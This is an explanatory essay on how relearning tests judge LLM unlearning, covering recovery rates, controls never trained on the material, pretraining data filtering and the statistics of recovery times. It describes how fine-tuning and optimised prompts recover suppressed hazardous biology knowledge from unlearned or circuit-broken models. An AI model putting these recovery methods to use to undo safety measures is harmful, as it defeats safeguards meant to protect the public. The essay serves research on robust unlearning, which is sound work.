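Relearning tests are usually stronger than prompting because further training can change the weights. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Łucki and colleagues in which a 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions before unlearning with RMU and 29.9% afterwards. Further training on only five examples from the retain set raised the score to 62.4%. Five examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

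Deeb and Roger designed their 2024 test to make this inference safe with more training data. They divided each collection of facts into five groups of 157, chosen so that knowing some facts would not help with the others. They unlearned all five groups from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, retrained it on four, and tested it on the fifth. They then calculated a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

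For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods, as long as unlearning had not badly damaged other abilities. However, guessing alone produces a recovery rate above zero. If the original model scores 80% and the unlearned model scores 25% by guessing among four options, the recovery rate is 25/80, or 31%.

This matters for their fourth dataset, a set of random birthdays that they had taught the model by fine-tuning. They could also test a model that had never seen the birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining. Two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, those two methods worked almost as well as never teaching the model the birthdays. The contrast with pretrained facts suggests that benchmarks such as TOFU, which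 add knowledge by fine-tuning, can make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

Newer methods often fail in the same way. *RepSelect* (2026) tried to remove a tendency to give answers that support animal abuse. Several older methods looked successful, but one pass of relearning almost completely reversed their effects. In *BLADE* (2026), one pass of training on the forget set weakened the unlearning achieved by both the new method and one of its closest rivals. That result is harder to interpret because the forget set contains the answers, so even a model that had never seen them would learn some of them.

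A more informative test is to train the model on part of the forgotten material and then question it about the rest. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) did this with a model that answered none of 20 questions on one forgotten topic. After this training, the model recovered little beyond the facts it was trained on. This is better evidence of removal than most methods can offer, though different training data might have recovered more.

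*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows how much the choice of relearning texts can matter. It compared harmless texts on the same topic as the forgotten material with harmless texts that shared only its sentence structure. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, training on the topical texts brought back none of the forgotten keywords, while the structurally similar texts restored them within a few updates. SCRUB suppressed the keywords soonest of the three unlearning methods, but the structurally similar texts still restored them completely. An evaluator who tried only the topical texts would have missed this recovery.

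### Reading a recovery curve

The increase in a model's score after relearning can also mislead. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), gradient ascent had damaged a 7-billion-parameter model so badly that its accuracy on general questions was 26.3%. Relearning raised its accuracy on the forgotten questions by 16.5 percentage points, but it also raised general accuracy to 54.5%, so much of the gain on the forgotten questions probably came from repairing the model. When the same model was unlearned with RMU instead, relearning raised its accuracy on the forgotten questions by 27.8 points from near chance. An evaluator has to test unrelated questions before and after relearning to tell these cases apart.

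Models also start relearning from different scores. If relearning takes one model from 30% to 50% and another from 45% to 55%, the second gains less but ends with a higher score. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) deals with this by saving copies of each model throughout unlearning and comparing those with nearly the same accuracy on the forgotten material.

Measuring recovery throughout relearning is more informative than measuring it once. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* trained each unlearned model on a tenth of TOFU's forget set and measured recovery eight times over 64 steps. On a scale where 0 means no recovery and 1 means a return to the original model's level, the existing method averaged 0.310, 0.352 and 0.324 with three training seeds. The improved version averaged 0.241, 0.218 and 0.224. The improvement appeared with every seed, so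 it is unlikely to be an accident of one run. But without a curve for models that never saw the forget set, we can't tell whether 0.22 is close to what those models would average. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes such a curve for TOFU. Its new method resisted relearning less than retraining without the forget set did, but more than several older methods.

Slow recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge or capability is gone either, since a developer can train for it. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes slow relearning an explicit goal. Deeb and Roger tested a model that other researchers had trained to resist fine-tuning. After searching a wider range of training settings, they recovered about as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

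### When the test teaches the answers

Feng and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that a test can give a model knowledge it didn't have. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors, ten per author, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although those questions were about different authors and the model had never seen the facts they tested. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess. An evaluator who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model could mistake it for recovered knowledge.

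An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained models on deliberately false texts about hazardous biology, hoping to make them even less knowledgeable, but this often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the texts familiarised the models with the subject's vocabulary and helped them exploit shortcuts in the questions.

Feng and colleagues also worry that an optimised prompt could itself contain the answers. Łucki and colleagues found 100-token strings that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on about 1,300 questions to nearly 55%. Storing the right answers to 55% of these questions, at 2 bits for a choice among four, takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or about 1,430 bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, which is enough to store those answers.

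This calculation shows that a string *could* contain the answers, but not that the search put them there. Łucki and colleagues used fewer than ten questions to find each string, so it is unclear how the string could have acquired the answers to the others. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model until it had memorised the test, then used seven questions to find a string that worked well on it. The same string raised the ordinary Llama model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the string carried knowledge into the model. But the ordinary model had never unlearned anything, so the string may instead have helped it use knowledge it already had, or a shortcut such as choosing long answers. A model pretrained without the relevant biology would have been a better subject for this experiment.

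The evidence that the scoring method affects results is harder to dispute. Given an optimised string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when the evaluator checked only which option letter the model preferred, but 26.3% when the model had to write the answer. A similar gap appeared after relearning, especially in models unlearned with negative preference optimisation. Models also recovered knowledge from fewer examples when the relearning data had the same format as the unlearning data. A single recovery figure therefore depends partly on whether the evaluator happened to use the developer's unlearning format.

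Feng and colleagues propose that evaluators state how much information a test may add to the model and report results in several formats. They also recommend memorisation tests as a minimum standard. One such test searches for the shortest prompt that makes a model produce a given text. If a ten-token prompt produces a 50-token passage, the model must supply much of the content itself, and they would count that as a failure to unlearn. If no short prompt works, the result is inconclusive.

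The limit on added information is hard to apply to relearning because even a few pages of training text contain far more bits than a set of multiple-choice answers. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops a measure that might help distinguish drawing out an existing capability from teaching a new one, but its examples are toy models. A more direct solution is to give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge and see how much it learns.

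### Comparing with models that never had the material

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that matching a control's behaviour is weak evidence that a model has lost a capability. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and a control on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the control's outputs on both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. Judged by outputs alone, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when they then trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the control.

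A third model supports this explanation. It started from random weights, learned to imitate the same control, and then learned Korean at about the control's speed. Imitation therefore doesn't make a model learn Korean faster, so the advantage must come from the bilingual model's earlier weights. The bilingual model had also trained on twice as much text, but that probably doesn't explain the advantage. A parallel experiment on arithmetic showed the same pattern, even though its control received extra English text in place of the multiplication and division problems.

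In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured this head start for biology, using 254-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia. One control left out the biology articles, and a stricter one also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They compared these with a model made to unlearn biology with RMU and with one trained by their own method, SGTM, which confines biology knowledge to a small group of units that the developer deletes after training. They then trained every model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model.

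| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Trained without biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Trained without biology and related fields | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

RMU's model needed only about 15% as much training as the controls, which is strong evidence that most of its knowledge remained. SGTM's model took as long as the stricter control, but it was also slightly worse on general text, and such damage alone might make a model relearn slowly. Shilov and colleagues therefore compared it with controls whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general performance. In the later stages, its curve merged with the curve of the control trained without biology, so damage may explain part of its early resistance.

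The two controls differ by 25 steps because "never trained on biology" can mean more than one thing, as can "retraining". That gap is small next to the 275 steps by which the unlearned model recovers sooner, but it would matter when judging a method that came within 20 steps of a control.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues built the largest controls of this kind. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, some on the full dataset and others on a version without text about hazardous biology. Their filter first searched for technical terms common in such text. The stricter version removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the last stage of training, the weaker version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which allowed some back in. Neither filter noticeably reduced the models' general abilities.

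The researchers then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards added after pretraining. Their scores rose more slowly than those of circuit-broken models, which had learned the material before it was suppressed.

The clearest evidence came from training the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to hazardous biology. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their scores on the hazardous questions, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The articles therefore hadn't taught the answers, so the knowledge the circuit-broken models regained must already have been in their weights. This answers the main objection by Feng and colleagues, at least for this comparison.

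The experiment provides a limited reference distribution. O'Brien and colleagues averaged four fine-tuning runs for each model, two that changed all the weights and two that trained only small added components, so the spread between runs mixes chance with a deliberate difference in method. The spread also can't show how a filtered model with another pretraining seed would behave, just as repeated unlearning of one original model can't show the variation between originals. The difference between filtered and circuit-broken models is probably too large for the seed to explain, but to judge a method that came close to filtering, an evaluator would need several filtered models with different pretraining seeds.

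The filtered models also lacked knowledge but could still use it when it was provided. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Circuit breaking made models worse at this, but no safeguard remained effective when further training was combined with access to the summaries. A developer could accept this result if they only needed to remove facts, but not if they needed to remove the capability, especially from a model that can search the web.

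### When recovery times overlap

Real results may be much less clear than RMU's 50 steps against 325. Suppose an evaluator has five control models with different training seeds and five unlearned models from different originals. The evaluator gives each the same further training and counts the steps until it reaches a fixed score on held-out questions:

| Models | Steps to recover | Mean |
|---|---|---|
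| Never trained on the material | 260, 300, 320, 350, 420 | 330 |
| Unlearned | 180, 240, 280, 310, 330 | 268 |

The unlearned models recover 62 steps sooner on average than the models never trained on the material. But the unlearned model is slower in 6 of the 25 possible pairs with one model of each kind. If the evaluator had tested only one of those 6 pairs, a developer could have reported that unlearning worked better than never training on the material.

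We can test the difference by counting pairs. If both groups came from the same distribution, all 252 ways of assigning the ten times to two groups of five would be equally likely. In 28 of them, the unlearned group would come out ahead in at least 19 of the 25 pairs, as it does here. The one-sided p-value is 28/252, or about 0.11, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level.

A statistically insignificant head start in relearning isn't evidence that the knowledge is gone. The standard deviation is about 60 steps in each group, so the 95% interval for the tested models' relearning time runs from 25 steps slower than the controls to about 149 steps faster. The data are compatible with no head start and also with one that saves nearly half the training. To establish absence, an evaluator would have to test enough models to rule out any head start above a limit set in advance,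 such as 10% of the controls' relearning time.

Far fewer models are enough if the two groups' recovery times don't overlap. When all five unlearned models recover before all five controls, the one-sided p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004. With three of each it is 1/20, so three seeds per group can just reach the 5% level only if every unlearned model recovers before every control.

### Capabilities that depend on the seed

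All this assumes that models without the forgotten material behave roughly alike, which isn't true for some capabilities. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on simple tasks, changing only the seed. For an addition task, they trained 200 models at each size on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. Larger models were more likely to succeed, but size did not determine whether any single model would.

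They found a similar split in grammar. Most of their larger models learned the correct rule for turning English statements into questions and scored 100% on new sentence types, while some learned a superficial rule and scored 0%. The split remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so marking answers as simply right or wrong didn't cause it.

For a capability like this, the reference is the probability that a model trained without the forget set has it. Suppose 60% of models acquire the capability whether or not they train on the forget set. A developer whose original model has the capability retrains once without the forget set and gets a model that lacks it. This result would occur by chance in 24% (0.6 × 0.4) of pairs of original and retrained models, so it doesn't prove that the capability came from the forget set.

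Adding more controls narrows the range slowly. If five models trained without the material all lack the capability, the true share of such models that have it could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. That limit falls to 26% with ten such models and to 5% with 59. If the capability appears in 60% of models trained with the material and 30% of those trained without it, an experiment needs about 40 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

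The criterion for successful removal then depends on the developer's goal. If the goal is to remove the influence of the forget set, unlearned models should have the capability about as often as retrained ones, so unlearning has not necessarily failed if a single model keeps it. If the capability is dangerous, even a 30% chance that retraining would produce it is too high, and the developer has to remove it from the deployed model rather than aim to match retraining.

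Relearning can also succeed or fail by chance. Zhao and colleagues replaced the top layer of a 500-million-parameter pretrained model with random weights and trained it further on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. They did this 80 times with different seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, some runs learned to give valid multiple-choice answers again, while others stayed near 0%. With more than 20%, every run relearned to give valid answers. All 80 runs started from the same weights below the top layer, so a failed run could not show that those weights lacked the ability.

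An evaluator who sees no recovery in one run should repeat the run with other seeds and more data. If recovery times fall into two groups, their average describes neither, so it is more useful to report the share of runs that recover and how long those runs take.
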